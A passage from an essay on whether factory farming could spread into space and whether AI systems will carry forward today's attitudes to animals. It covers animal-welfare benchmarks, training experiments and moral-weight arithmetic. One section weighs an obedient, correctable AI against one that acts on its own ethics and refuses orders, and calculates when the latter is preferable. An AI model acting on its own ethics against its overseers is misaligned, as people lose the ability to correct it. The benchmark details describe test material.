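|---|---|---|---|
| Land animals slaughtered per planet each year | 80 billion | 8 billion | 10 |
| Duration | 1 trillion years | 10 billion years, the lifetime of a star like the Sun | 100 |
| Planets per star | 1,000 | 0.003, if 300 million of the Milky Way's planets are habitable | about 330,000 |
| Stars settled | 10²¹ | 10¹⁸, one in a thousand of those | 1,000 |

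The figure depends most on the number of planets per star. Without constructed planets, it falls to about 2 × 10⁴¹. With all four modest values, it is about 2 × 10³⁵, which is still more than a trillion trillion years of slaughter at the 2024 rate, so using lower inputs does not make farming on this scale unimportant.

Bentham's Bulldog introduces the figure as an expected number, but none of the inputs is a probability, so the calculation gives the total if every reachable star has a thousand farming planets. Elsewhere he puts the chance that factory farming spreads to the stars at about 50%. That is close to his 40% chance that people never abolish it, so he seems to assume that farms that survive on Earth would also spread. Tse gives a 0.5% chance that people farm vertebrates throughout the reachable universe, even at a tenth of the 2017 rate. Both numbers are guesses, but they differ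 by a factor of a hundred, mainly because he and Tse disagree about whether settlers would take farms with them.

### Why settlers might leave animals behind

In an early settlement, every kilogram of feed takes up launch capacity or greenhouse space, and an animal turns only part of its feed into food. A crew that eats its crops directly can use a smaller greenhouse and less equipment that might break down. Distant settlements can't rely on imported food, because a return trip to Saturn's moons could take well over a decade with present rockets, and packaged food keeps for perhaps five to seven years.

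This argument weakens as a civilisation grows. If Tse's 700 quadrillion people captured all the Sun's output, each would have more than 500 megawatts. Growing one person's food under lamps takes tens of kilowatts, so even a diet that wasted most of its crops on animals would use a trivial share of that power. A society with that much energy would leave animals out only if it did not want them or had a better use for the energy.

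Ben West imagines a company that wants to mine Venus. It could spend a fortune making the planet habitable for human miners, or it could send robots that withstand the heat, think faster than people and make better decisions. It would obviously send the robots, and robots don't eat meat. If most work off Earth is like this, machines could settle a large part of the galaxy without any farms.

People who did go would have little reason to terraform. Earth's surface receives only about one two-billionth of the Sun's light, and nearly all of a planet's mass is useful to its inhabitants only for its gravity. Mars has about as much surface as Earth has dry land, while by one calculation the asteroid Ceres could supply material for habitats with more than a hundred times that area. The calculation is plausible, since at a hundred times that area there would still be about 60 tonnes of Ceres for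 every square metre of floor. Builders could also start with one small habitat and add others, whereas a half-terraformed planet would be useless.

If people settle space mostly in built habitats rather than on planets, they will create few new unmanaged oceans and forests, where wild animals would be most numerous. Some enthusiasts might still want a real planet. But a civilisation that could construct a thousand planets around each star, as the larger estimate assumes, could get vastly more living space by building habitats from the same material.

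### Why they might take animals anyway

People often keep making inefficient products because they like them. Silk is one of the least efficient fibres to make, yet China killed at least 17 billion silkworms for it in 2018. Early designers of space settlements assumed that settlers would eat meat. Gerard O'Neill, the physicist who popularised large rotating habitats, wrote in 1974 that much of the settlers' protein would come from poultry and pork. Cultivated meat was only an idea then, so his prediction is weak evidence about what settlers would choose now. But some settlers would probably still pay extra for an "authentic" chicken.

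Governments could also require companies to send people into space for work that robots would do better. West says that American ports have to pay dock workers to do nothing after machines have taken over their jobs, and he can imagine lobbyists winning a similar rule that requires mining companies to send humans to other planets. Preventing such a rule is one of the few ways he sees to influence the world after advanced AI. Human miners would need food, but the rule would not require companies to raise chickens for them.

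Animals could also be used in space to filter water or process waste. *Could future astronauts use oysters as water filters?* (Howell, 2026) describes a prototype demonstrated in April 2026, and the Lunar Hatch design uses worms and shrimps to process waste. Machines could do either job, but oysters can reproduce, which is an advantage when spare parts take months to arrive. A settlement that used animals this way might keep them even if everyone there was vegan.

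The argument about robots also assumes that people are willing to let machines occupy most of space. One animal advocate puts the chance that only biological beings can be conscious at about 15%. If that is true, a galaxy full of computers would contain no conscious beings, and anyone who wanted conscious beings there would have to send biological ones, perhaps as genetic sequences from which a probe could grow people on arrival. The outcome depends more on what settlers believe than on what is true, so a civilisation wrongly convinced that computers cannot feel might fill space with biological people, and perhaps with their animals.

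Even if machines made up nearly all of a spacefaring civilisation, the biological remainder could be large. If one in a million of Tse's 700 quadrillion people were biological, that would be 700 billion people, more than 80 times the present human population. The efficiency argument is a good reason to expect farmed animals to be a tiny part of such a civilisation, but there could still be more of them than there are animals on Earth.

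### Parks, and the animals in the soil

Settlers who spent their lives in a rotating space habitat would probably want parks with trees. Animals in these parks would be hard to classify as wild or farmed, because managers would choose every species, control the weather and decide what to do if the rabbits bred too fast. They could leave out predators and parasites, or include them to make the park more like nature on Earth.

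Most of the animals would arrive in soil, without anyone wanting them. Soil arthropods average roughly 67,000 per square metre of land worldwide. One square kilometre of park with average soil would contain about 67 billion, more than twice the number of farmed land animals alive on Earth. Nearly all would be mites and springtails, whose sentience is very doubtful, but about 340 million would be ants.

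A settlement's farms would have trouble matching the number of animals in its soil. If a settlement of a million people kept as many farmed animals per person as the world does now, it would have about 64 million alive at any time, mostly fish and shrimps. A park with one square metre per resident would hold five times as many ants. Designers could keep soil animals out by growing plants without soil or by sterilising the soil first, but living soil recycles nutrients, and few people would see the mites in it as a reason to do without it.

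If millions of biological people go to space, parks in built habitats therefore look like the most likely way for large numbers of animals to end up there. Farms will probably come before parks, and they would matter more than parks to anyone who gives no weight to ants and mites.

If hardly any biological people go into space, directed panspermia and simulations are the main remaining ways for animal suffering to spread there. Panspermia is cheap, but even with microbes engineered to evolve quickly, animals might take three million years to appear. Probes travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could cross the galaxy in about one million years, so a spreading civilisation would usually reach a seeded planet before anything on it could suffer. Panspermia therefore matters most if civilisation collapses soon after the launch or decides to leave the planets alone.

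Simulated animals are harder to judge. They could outnumber all the others, since computers can run in places where no animal could live. But a game only needs its deer to look frightened, so its makers would be tempted to save money on computing by not simulating the feeling of fear. The simulations of evolution that worry Tomasik are a greater danger, because their makers might need minds that work like real ones.

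### Decisions that would show which way things are going

The first decision is what to install at a lunar base. If space agencies build greenhouses but no fish tanks, animal farms in space will look less likely. If they fund a permanent tank after the first flights, later settlements will have a proven design to copy, and crews may come to expect fish. An agency that approved animal farming could at least limit crowding and set rules for slaughter before the first harvest, when no industry would exist to object.

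Rights to asteroids and planets will matter more in the long run. Licences would favour biological settlers if they required holders to keep people on site, and would otherwise favour machines. Building codes for habitats could list permitted species, require sterilised soil or make somebody responsible for the animals' welfare. If the codes covered only air, radiation and fire, landscape designers would decide these matters.

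The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 obliges states to avoid harmful contamination of other worlds, and space agencies sterilise some spacecraft for this reason. These rules are mainly meant to protect the search for alien life, and enforcement is weak. Governments could extend the sterilisation rules to probes bound for other stars and ban deliberately seeding other worlds with life. If they refused, or if a private group launched microbes and faced no penalty, panspermia would become a much more serious possibility.

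## Whether AI systems would carry forward today's attitudes to animals

AI systems may soon do much of the work of regulators, farm managers and designers of space habitats, whose decisions will help determine how animals live. Eckerström Liedholm fears that these systems will do that work much as people would, because he expects an AI that serves people well to share roughly today's average values, which tolerate factory farming. Such an AI could disregard animals even if it turned out exactly as its makers intended, so he calls this indifference in some sense "a feature rather than a bug" of current alignment work.

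Today's attitudes to animals would determine how the AI transition turns out for animals only if AI systems absorbed today's average values, kept them through later rounds of training and passed them on to more capable successors. Those successors would also need enough influence for their values to matter. Any of these steps could fail, which could leave animals better or worse off.

### What people say and what they buy

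People express more concern for farmed animals in surveys than their shopping suggests. Michael Dickens, in *Which is better for sentient beings*, cites a 2017 poll by the research group Sentience Institute in which 49% of Americans supported a ban on factory farming and 33% a ban on all animal farming. Eckerström Liedholm concludes from what people buy that many give almost no weight to the suffering of factory-farmed animals. The two findings are compatible. Someone can vote for a ban on factory farming and still buy cheap chicken until it takes effect, because her own purchase makes almost no difference and a ban would bind everyone.

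Concern for wild animals is weaker and more selective. The surveys that Eckerström Liedholm reviews show some concern in principle, but much less for "pests" such as rats and for animals that are hard to relate to, such as flies. People support some narrow ways of helping wild animals, but he doubts that this support would extend to large projects for the animals' own sake.

"Average present-day values" could therefore mean several things. An AI that learned from opinion polls might help to close factory farms, while one that learned from what people buy would help keep them in business. Neither would be likely to do much for wild fish. Language models learn first from a third source, the text that people have written, and then from examples and ratings that developers choose.

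### What models have picked up

In 2024 DeepMind researchers kept a list of more than 200 ways to evaluate AI's effects on society, none of which considered animals. Ghose, Tse and colleagues (2024) pointed this out in *The Case for Animal-Friendly AI* and built a prototype test. They put 24 questions about each of 17 animals to ChatGPT 4 and Claude 2.1, and had the models answer from eight points of view, including public opinion. ChatGPT 4 then graded each answer from 0 to 100 on how far it considered the animal's own perspective. The models had evidently learned which animals people care about, since in one set of results the answers given from the standpoint of public opinion averaged 92 for dogs, 57 for chickens, 45 for pigs and 23 for shrimps.

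A model can identify speciesism, or discrimination on the basis of species, without classifying it as morally wrong. *Speciesism in AI* (Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models on 1,003 short speciesist statements, most of them everyday remarks, such as someone praising a pigskin jacket. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the statements, and three people checked them. The researchers asked each model whether each statement was speciesist and, separately, whether it was morally wrong. On average, the models classified 86% of the statements as speciesist but only 34% as wrong. They classified as wrong 49% of the statements about fur, 38% of those about hunting, 30% of those about leather and 28% of those about meat, an order that roughly matches how Western societies view these practices.

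The researchers did not put the same statements to people, so the 34% may not be as damning as it looks. In a survey that Dickens cites, 13% of the general public said it was wrong to eat animals. That survey asked a different question, but models that condemn more than a quarter of casual remarks about meat may well be stricter than the public.

Jotautaitė and colleagues did compare seven models with people on other tests, with mixed results:

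- On a scale from 1 to 7, where higher scores mean more speciesist attitudes, American adults averaged about 3.6. The models scored between 1.8 and 3.3.
- When two boats were sinking and only one could be rescued, the models nearly always saved one person rather than even 100 dogs or pigs. They favoured humans more strongly than adults did, and far more strongly than children aged five to nine.
- When a person and a chimpanzee with equal mental abilities both needed the same medicine, people favoured the human and the models favoured neither. If the chimpanzee had the greater abilities, five of the seven models favoured the chimpanzee.

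The researchers tentatively suggest that the models respond to mental ability rather than to species. That might help chimpanzees, but it would be bad for shrimps and insects, which are by far the most numerous farmed animals. The researchers also warn that these questionnaires may have been in the models' training data, and that mentioning mental ability in a question may be enough to make a model treat it as important.

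The models' own writing followed customary attitudes more closely. Jotautaitė and colleagues asked four models to continue sentences about killing, processing or eating an animal. The models went along with the sentence 59% of the time on average when the animal was a pig, cow or chicken, but refused 95% of the time when it was a cat, dog or dolphin. They justified violence in 19.4% of the continuations about farmed animals and 0.6% of the others.

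Concern for animals did not reliably increase with model capability. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet judged 30%, 19% and 21% of the statements to be wrong. The researchers see this as weak evidence against the idea that aligning AI better with people will automatically make it better for animals.

### Good answers and harmful bookings

Other tests examine the advice models give. AnimalHarmBench, which Arturs Kanepajs and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses questions from Reddit and synthetic questions to test whether a model's answers risk harm to animals. A later test originally had the same name, but its developers now call it ANIMA, short for Animal Norms In Moral Assessment. The UK AI Security Institute's *ANIMA* page treats the two as separate benchmarks.

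ANIMA began with 26 questions and now has 115, covering farming, wildlife management, research, city planning and encounters with unfamiliar or fictional species. Another model marks each answer as a pass or a fail on up to 13 points, such as whether it mentions a large harm to animals that the question did not raise, or whether it admits uncertainty. Some questions are controls, which check that the model does not extend concern to things that are not plausibly sentient. A model that refuses to discuss animals scores badly. In early results, the major models' scores ranged from 0.650 out of 1 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.704 for Grok-4-fast. Ten models' scores varied more on *MORU*, a broader test of compassion under moral uncertainty, from 67.6 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 84.4 for GPT-5.2.

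Compassionate answers need not lead to compassionate actions. Woodward, Tidmarsh and colleagues (2026), in *Would your AI travel agent book a bullfight*, gave models real booking tools and recorded what they bought for customers who had said nothing about animal welfare. The benchmark, Travel Agent Compassion (TAC), varies the price, rating and position of each option so that none of these can explain the choices. A second version adds one sentence to the model's instructions, asking it to consider the welfare of all sentient beings. *Your AI travel agent would book you a bullfight* gives these results, where a higher figure means that the model more often chose options that spared animals:

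| Model | Usual instructions | With the added sentence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 45.1% | 70.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.8% | 42.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.6% | 81.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.9% | 79.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31.2% | 49.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.6% | 34.7% |

GPT-5.2 did best on both *MORU* and the usual version of TAC, yet it spared animals in fewer than half of its bookings. The UK AI Security Institute's *TAC Evaluation Report* says most models scored zero on animal racing and captive shows without the added sentence, and takes the results as a sign that the models were not actively thinking about welfare. The Claude models could apparently recognise the problem but acted on it only when asked. The added sentence made little difference to GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Flash.

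Later tests have covered newer models, including ten in Woodward and colleagues' July 2026 version. Another benchmark, MANTA, uses 1,088 five-turn conversations to test whether models keep to their values under pressure. It tested seven models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and some changed rank considerably as the pressure continued, according to a machine-written summary on Pulse Augur. If the summary is accurate, a model's first answer doesn't reliably predict its answers later in the conversation.

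### Written rules

Few official documents about AI mention animals. Peter Singer and Yip Fai Tse's review of about 70 ethical guidelines and policy documents on AI found only two that explicitly mentioned animal welfare. Since then, Anthropic has added a reference to animal welfare to Claude's constitution, which sets out the values it wants its models to hold. The current version dates from 21 January 2026, according to Mor, Abend and colleagues in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, also mentions animals briefly. Its text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, lists "non-human welfare" among the examples that developers of the most advanced models must draw on when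 they identify large-scale risks. But it is not one of the four risks that every signatory has to assess, which are weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. After considering animal welfare, a company could therefore decide that it does not meet the code's definition of a systemic risk and take no further action.

Mentioning animal welfare in a model's constitution does not guarantee that the model will act on it. Anthropic's guidance tells Claude models to consider animal welfare, but the two Claude models avoided harm to animals in only about a third of their bookings. *Your AI travel agent would book you a bullfight* calls this an alignment failure. Anthropic could reply that a travel agent should mostly book what the customer wants. Eckerström Liedholm would rather a constitution mention animal welfare in general terms than set a strict rule,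 such as never helping to plan a meal with meat, because a model might apply a strict rule even where it does harm, and many users would dislike it.

### Teaching a model compassion

If models learn ordinary attitudes to animals from ordinary text, developers could add different text to their training. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, tried this with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. *Midtraining* is an extra stage between a model's first training on general text and its later training as an assistant. The researchers had another model write about 2,500 documents from a template that presented compassion for animals as something that helpful, honest AI assistants naturally develop. The template attributed this claim to institutions picked at random from a list of 50. The documents described concern for welfare as part of how competent organisations work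 and linked it to better results, rather than telling the model to care about animals.

For comparison, the researchers trained a second copy of the model on questions about animals paired with compassionate answers. They then gave both copies further training on ordinary examples that had nothing to do with animals, since any developer would do this before releasing a model. These are the scores on ANIMA:

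| Ordinary examples added | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% | 36.4 points |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% | 6.2 points |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% | 0.5 points |

The documents worked far better at first, but training on 2,500 ordinary examples removed over four-fifths of their advantage, and 5,000 removed nearly all of it. Both copies had learned from material that favoured animals, so both could have kept some compassion even as the gap between them closed. But an earlier report on the same benchmark listed a score of 55.5% for this model before any compassion training. If the conditions were similar, the documents left no visible benefit after 5,000 ordinary examples.

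The comparison was also uneven, because the first copy learned from about 27 times as much text about compassion as the second. The second copy's score rose by 11 points during training unrelated to animals, which suggests that ANIMA partly measures skill at answering questions. Nobody has yet checked whether the marking model's scores match those of human experts.

Compassion for animals seemed to carry over to people. Brazilek and Tidmarsh compared a model trained on the animal documents with one trained in the same way on documents about urban density. The first model showed more compassion for people on a 15-question test, although its documents never mentioned people. The difference remained after ordinary training. The researchers found no significant change in general ability, in resistance to misuse or in two tests of power-seeking and willingness to accept correction. This is modest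 evidence against the fear that concern for animals must come at people's expense. But the model was small, and it did not have to choose between people and animals, as a system running a country's food supply might have to.

Such effects may not always fade. Tice and colleagues found in 2025 that documents about well-behaved AI had effects that lasted through later training. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suspect that the order of training matters. They added their documents to a model already trained as an assistant, while Tice and colleagues started with one that was not. If the effects of early training last longer, the attitudes a model picks up from ordinary text may last too, and a late correction may be easy to undo.

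### Passing values to the next model

Today's models matter for the long run mainly through their successors. According to Vaintrob and West, values might persist because developers may keep similar training methods, copy passages from one constitution into the next, or use today's models to write training material for new ones. Brazilek and Tidmarsh tested this last route by having different models write training documents from the same template. A model trained on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's documents scored 46.7% on ANIMA, while those trained on documents by Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok-4-Fast scored 38.4% and 37.3%. They trained only one model on each set, so part of the difference may be chance, but the result suggests that which model writes the training text can matter as much as the instructions it is given.

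Future developers might also train AI in a completely different way, in which case today's indifference to animals and today's corrections for it might not survive. Commercial pressure could also change how AI treats animals. A company whose model lectures customers about veal may lose them to a rival, and an AI that raises a farm's costs by treating animals kindly may lose the contract to one that doesn't. Markets can therefore undo good values in an AI, as they do in farmers today, or make bad values irrelevant if cultivated meat becomes cheap enough.

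### An AI that obeys and an AI with its own ethics

If developers learn to control what an advanced AI values, they could build one that does what the people in charge of it want and lets them correct it, which researchers call *corrigible*. They could instead build one that acts on its own ethics and refuses orders it considers wrong. An obedient AI could be very safe for people but terrible for chickens. *Safe AI and moral AI* argues more generally that safety and morality are separate, because a rude, dishonest chatbot may be harmless if only people in a laboratory can use it, and an AI that faithfully follows a moral standard may still be dangerous.

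Dickens compares three versions of a superintelligent AI. He gives more than a 75% chance of a good result for nonhuman beings if the AI permanently adopts something like coherent extrapolated volition (the values people would hold after ideal reflection), and more than 60% if it is obedient. He ranks an AI with today's values fixed in place last. He thinks such an AI would probably not be terrible, but would lose most of what the future could offer. Nobody can later correct an AI with fixed ethics, so the result depends on whether its designers chose those ethics well.

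Dickens's confidence in reflection comes partly from surveys of philosophers. In 2020, 45% of them said that eating animals is wrong, compared with 13% of the general public. The share was 54% among specialists in ethical theory and 57% among those in applied ethics. Dickens infers that the harder people think about ethics, the more likely they are to reach this conclusion. But people who already worry about animals may be more likely to become ethicists, so the figures do not show that reflection changed anyone's mind. In an earlier study he cites, ethicists condemned meat more often than other philosophers did but ate it at similar rates. Dickens thinks ideal reflection would bring their behaviour into line with their beliefs. He concedes that people might instead change their beliefs to accept cruelty to animals, but he considers this unlikely.

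Many philosophers think that causing harm is worse than allowing it. An AI that shared this view might close factory farms but do nothing to help wild animals. Dickens replies that such an AI would still help them if it thought preventing suffering was good and could do so with few resources, even if it didn't consider this a duty.

Taking Dickens's lower limits as estimates, we can work out when fixed ethics would be worth the gamble. Suppose that an AI with today's values fixed in place has a 20% chance of being good for animals, an invented figure. Let *q* be the chance that designers who aim for ideal values succeed, and suppose that they otherwise fix today's values by mistake. Fixed ethics then beats obedience if

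0.75 × *q* + 0.20 × (1 − *q*) > 0.60,

which requires *q* to be above about 73%. Designers who are less sure of themselves than that should build an obedient AI. The sum leaves out the danger to people. Eckerström Liedholm guesses that ideal values would be much harder to build in than obedience, and that a failed attempt would be more likely to end badly for humans.

How an obedient AI treats animals depends on its instructions. The travel test showed this on a small scale, when the same Claude models booked very differently after being asked to consider all sentient beings. A government that cared about animals could give that instruction to every AI system it ran, while a poultry company could tell its own systems to maximise profit per shed. Obedience is therefore better for animals if the people in charge come to care more about them and have the power to act on it, but an AI with well-chosen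 ethics would do better if their concern stops growing. Dickens mentions a compromise, in which the AI has a few fixed principles and accepts correction on everything else. A fixed principle against inflicting severe suffering for trivial gains would rule out most factory farms without settling what to do about wild fish, but its designers would still have to get it right the first time.

### Using AI to keep one's beliefs

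The case for obedience assumes that people will use the time it gives them to reflect. Buck Shlegeris, who works on AI safety, doubts that many will. He imagines a future in which neither AI nor a dictator has seized power, and people share the new wealth widely enough that nobody needs a job. But AI-made entertainment and highly personal manipulation have made the outside world frightening, and parents have good reason to shield their children from it.

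AI would also make it easy to shield children from outside ideas. It could write thousands of gripping novels that fit a community's beliefs, teach advanced mathematics without ever mentioning evolution, and check every message for signs of doubt. Children could grow up apart from everyone else without giving up a career. If medicine also stopped people from dying of old age, a younger generation might never replace the elders who made the rules. Shlegeris imagines a Christian community in the year 3000 that still teaches that the Earth is less than ten thousand years old.

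Shlegeris argues that if most people had to choose between a belief central to their identity and the principle of believing what they would believe if they were better informed, they would keep the belief. If an AI told them they were wrong, he says, they would switch to one that agreed with them. He presents this as a possibility worth exploring, not a confident forecast, and he does not discuss animals.

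For some people, such as families who have raised cattle for generations, animal farming may be central enough for his argument to apply directly. For most, eating meat is more a habit than a belief. They already ignore arguments against it, so an assistant that never raised the subject would be enough to protect the habit. The travel agents behaved much like this under their usual instructions. AI could equally help vegans or Jains, whose religion forbids harming animals, to raise children who share their concern. The result might be communities with very different farms. If nine-tenths of the world gave up factory farming and the rest carried on eating as people did in 2024, farms would still slaughter about 8.8 billion land animals a year.

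Shlegeris also thinks it plausible that only people alive at the start of the AI transition, not their descendants, would keep the right to vote. Communities that had protected their beliefs could then remain a voting bloc forever. An obedient AI would do what these voters wanted, so early 21st-century attitudes to animals could last even if no AI shared them.

### What a high score would tell us

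*An empirical review of the Animal Harm Benchmark* examines what would make a benchmark score meaningful, including whether a higher score goes with a lower risk of harm. Even a well-calibrated test would not show whether the model acts on its answers, whether later training preserves them, or whether people let the model make decisions.

Suppose, using invented figures, that AI systems score well on animal benchmarks in 60% of the futures that turn out well for animals and in 50% of those that turn out badly. Someone who starts with Eckerström Liedholm's 30% chance of a good outcome and then sees high scores should raise that estimate only to about 34%. The scores would be stronger evidence if the AI systems that took the tests also made the decisions, because high scores would then be much rarer in bad futures.

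Tests of agents that spend money would come closer to this. Researchers could put an AI in charge of a canteen's food budget or the design of a poultry shed, make decent treatment of the animals cost a little more, and repeat the test after each round of training. If the agent kept paying extra for slower-growing chickens without being asked, that would be much better evidence of concern for animals than an essay it wrote on animal ethics. Its owner could still order it to stop, however.

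## How much counting animals changes the ranking of futures

An AI that runs a canteen can spare chickens only by spending money that people could have used for something else, so somebody has to decide how much a chicken's welfare is worth. Anyone who ranks whole futures faces the same question on a larger scale. The simplest method is to work out a total for each kind of being and add the totals together:

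*Total value* = the sum, over kinds of being, of *number* × *moral weight* × *average welfare* × *duration*

The number is how many beings are alive at a typical moment. A person has a moral weight of 1. Average welfare runs from −1, the worst life a being of that kind can have, to +1, the best, with 0 for a life that is neither good nor bad for the one living it. Duration is in years, so the total is in years of the best possible human life.

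Suppose a future has 10 billion people with a welfare of +0.8 each and 30 billion farmed birds and mammals at −0.5. If *w* is the moral weight of a farmed animal relative to a person, then each year the people add 10 × 0.8 = 8 billion and the animals subtract 30 × 0.5 × *w* = 15*w* billion. The two cancel when *w* is 8/15, or about 0.53, so someone who thinks a chicken or a pig counts for less than half as much as a person can call this future good on balance. If there are also 100 billion farmed fish with the same moral weight and welfare, the animals subtract 65*w* billion, and the two cancel when *w* is only about 0.12.

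### Where moral weights come from

Rethink Priorities' *Welfare Range Estimates* gives the most detailed figures, covering 11 farmed species. It assumes that welfare consists only of good and bad feelings (hedonism) and that equal amounts of welfare count equally, whoever has them. Under these assumptions, how much an animal counts at any moment depends on its *welfare range*, the distance between the best and the worst it can feel.

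Because nobody can measure the intensity of a feeling directly, the researchers asked what feelings might be for, such as helping an animal learn or choose between options. They then searched the scientific literature for over 100 traits connected with those functions. They combined the results in several models and adjusted them for how fast each species may experience time and how likely it is to be sentient. The resulting welfare ranges are on a scale where a person's is 1.

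| Animal | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pig | 0.005 | 0.515 | 1.031 |
| Chicken | 0.002 | 0.332 | 0.869 |
| Carp | 0 | 0.089 | 0.568 |
| Salmon | 0 | 0.056 | 0.513 |
| Shrimp | 0 | 0.031 | 1.149 |
| Black soldier fly | 0 | 0.013 | 0.196 |
| Silkworm | 0 | 0.002 | 0.073 |

The chicken's figure compares the strength of feelings at a single moment. It does not mean that three chickens are worth one person, because a person lives much longer. To compare whole lives, Rethink Priorities' *An Introduction to the Moral Weight Project* multiplies the welfare range by the lifespan. An animal with a range of 0.5 that lives for 10 years has a sixteenth of the capacity for welfare of a person who lives for 80. The formula above needs no adjustment for lifespan, because it uses the number of animals alive at once.

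The medians are very uncertain. The chicken's 95th percentile is over 400 times its 5th. Brobin (2026), in *Reasons To Be Skeptical Of Rethink Priorities's Moral Weights Project*, objects mainly to a model that in effect counts how many of 48 behavioural traits a species has. Scientists have never looked for many of these traits in some species, so a low score may only mean that few people have studied the animal. The model also treats traits as present or absent, so it scores the social life of a shrimp the same as that of a bonobo. A list of 5,000 narrow traits might have favoured clever animals much more. Some traits may not belong on the list, since being able to feel anxiety may not make an animal feel anything more intensely.

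Bob Fischer, who wrote up the estimates, agreed with all of this in reply and called the models "toy models". He added that the errors pull in different directions, since more research on fish and flies would probably raise their figures, while scoring traits by degree would lower them. In defence of the estimates, he thinks it reasonable to assume that species differ little in how intensely they can feel, and to accept larger differences only with evidence. The results depend heavily on that assumption. Someone who instead assumed that a fly's feelings are faint until shown otherwise could read the same literature and arrive at far smaller numbers.

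The main alternative is to count neurons. According to Reason's *Counting Neurons and the Moral Standing of People vs. Animals*, William MacAskill uses neuron counts as a rough proxy and calculates that people outweigh all farmed animals, including fish, by thirty to one. If that is right, and welfare runs from −1 to +1, no amount of misery on farms could outweigh the good in 8 billion happy lives. But many neurons may have nothing to do with feeling. Brobin points out that some serve purely intellectual tasks, and that neurons differ in size, firing speed and number of connections.

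A single formula can express both approaches. Grilo (2025), in *Total number of neurons and welfare of animal populations*, sets an animal's weight equal to its share of a human's neurons, raised to a power *x*:

*weight* = (animal's neurons ÷ human's neurons)ˣ

A chicken has about 221 million neurons and a person about 86 billion. With *x* = 1, weight is proportional to neurons, and a chicken's weight is 0.0026. With *x* = 0.5, Grilo's best guess, it is the square root of the neuron ratio, or 0.051. With *x* = 0.188 it is 0.33, almost exactly the median in the table, and Grilo finds that this power also fits Fischer's later estimates for other species fairly well. The two camps therefore disagree largely about the value of *x*, which nobody knows how to measure.

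### The example with real numbers

There are about 8.1 billion people, 31 billion farmed land animals and 223 billion farmed fish. If welfare stays at +0.8 per person and −0.5 per animal, and all animals have the same weight, the land animals' negative welfare cancels out the people's positive welfare when each animal counts 0.42 times as much as a person. Including the fish lowers that threshold to 0.05.

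But chickens and fish probably do not have the same weight, and farms also hold shrimps and insects. The next table gives each group its own weight and multiplies by a welfare of −0.5. For simplicity, it treats all land animals as chickens, all insects as black soldier flies and, under Rethink Priorities' weights, all fish as carp. The totals are in billions per year.

| Group | Alive now | Rethink Priorities' medians | Square root of neurons | Proportional to neurons |
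|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (at +0.8) | 8.1 billion | +6.5 | +6.5 | +6.5 |
| Land animals | 31 billion | −5.1 | −0.8 | −0.04 |
| Fish | 223 billion | −9.9 | −1.2 | −0.01 |
| Shrimps | 230 billion | −3.6 | −0.1 | −0.0001 |
| Insects | 38 billion | −0.2 | −0.01 | Almost 0 |
| **Total** | | **−12.4** | **+4.4** | **+6.4** |

With Rethink Priorities' weights, the land animals alone offset about four-fifths of the human good, and adding the fish makes the total for today's world negative, even though its people are doing well. With either of the neuron-based weights, the total is positive.

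The negative result is less secure than it looks. Rethink Priorities says that giving up hedonism might reduce the animal figures by about two-thirds. If every animal's weight fell by exactly that much, the animals would subtract 6.3 billion and the people would add 6.5 billion, which are almost equal amounts. Rethink Priorities also considers a discount because the literature search ruled out few traits. It thinks a discount of 25% to 50%, which would leave the total negative, might be sensible, but that one of 90%, which would make the total positive, would not be.

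Uncertainty about the number of animals matters much less. If the 23 billion land animals that Our World in Data reports for factory farms have lives valued at −0.5 and the rest have neutral lives, the total rises from −12.4 to −11.1. Using the low estimate of broiler numbers has a similar effect.

Whether farmed animals outweigh people depends heavily on how bad life on a farm is. In an illustration of its method, Rethink Priorities assumes that a caged hen's welfare is halfway down the negative part of her range. With its weights, farmed animals outweigh people if their average welfare is below −0.17. Grilo uses much lower welfare figures, −2.27 for broilers, −5.38 for farmed fish and −8.77 for farmed shrimps, because he does not assume that the worst an animal can feel is only as bad as the best is good. With his figures, farmed animals outweigh people about two and a half times even if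 animals are weighted by the square root of their neuron counts, but they do not outweigh people if the weights are proportional to neuron counts. Grilo writes in his summary that the farmed animals he counts have 1.87 times as many neurons as people, but the figures in his table add up to 1.87%.

### Fifty years of farming, or a million

Permanence matters so much to advocates because the total harm depends on how long factory farming lasts. In the Rethink Priorities column, each year with factory farms has a total of −12.4 billion, and each year after they close has a total of +6.5 billion. Making up for fifty years of farming would take about 96 farm-free years, which is a short time for a civilisation that lasts a million years. If the farms never close, the cumulative total keeps falling.

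In an article for the *Journal of Moral Philosophy*, O'Brien (2024) estimates that vertebrates outnumber people by at least a thousand to one, and asks what follows if the ratio stays the same as both populations grow. In the formula, multiplying every population by a thousand multiplies the total by a thousand and keeps its sign, so −12.4 billion a year becomes −12.4 trillion, and +6.4 billion becomes +6.4 trillion. If two people disagree about whether today's world is good on balance, their valuations of a plan to make a thousand copies of it across the Solar System would be a thousand times further apart.

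The ratio is unlikely to stay constant. Rethink Priorities forecasts that, from its latest estimates to 2033, the number of farmed fish alive at one time will rise by 16%, shrimps by 73% and insects by nearly 1,000%. At the weights above, the harm on farms would grow by more than a third, faster than the human population. Wild populations could shrink. O'Brien discusses a report which found that monitored vertebrate populations have fallen by an average of 68% since 1970. But O'Brien notes that the report tracks biodiversity, and that the total number of animals could still be stable or rising because small species can replace large ones.

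Vast numbers of digital minds would change the result more than any of this. Eckerström Liedholm accepts that almost all future experience might belong to simulated minds that resemble neither people nor animals. Suppose a trillion digital minds, each with a weight of 1, lived at +0.5. They would add 500 billion a year, and the 18.9 billion that farmed animals subtract would be less than 4% of the good and bad in the sum. The total would be large and positive even though just as many chickens suffered as before. Whether that future is a success depends on whether happiness in one place can make up for misery in another, which the formula assumes.

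### Ants, mites and people

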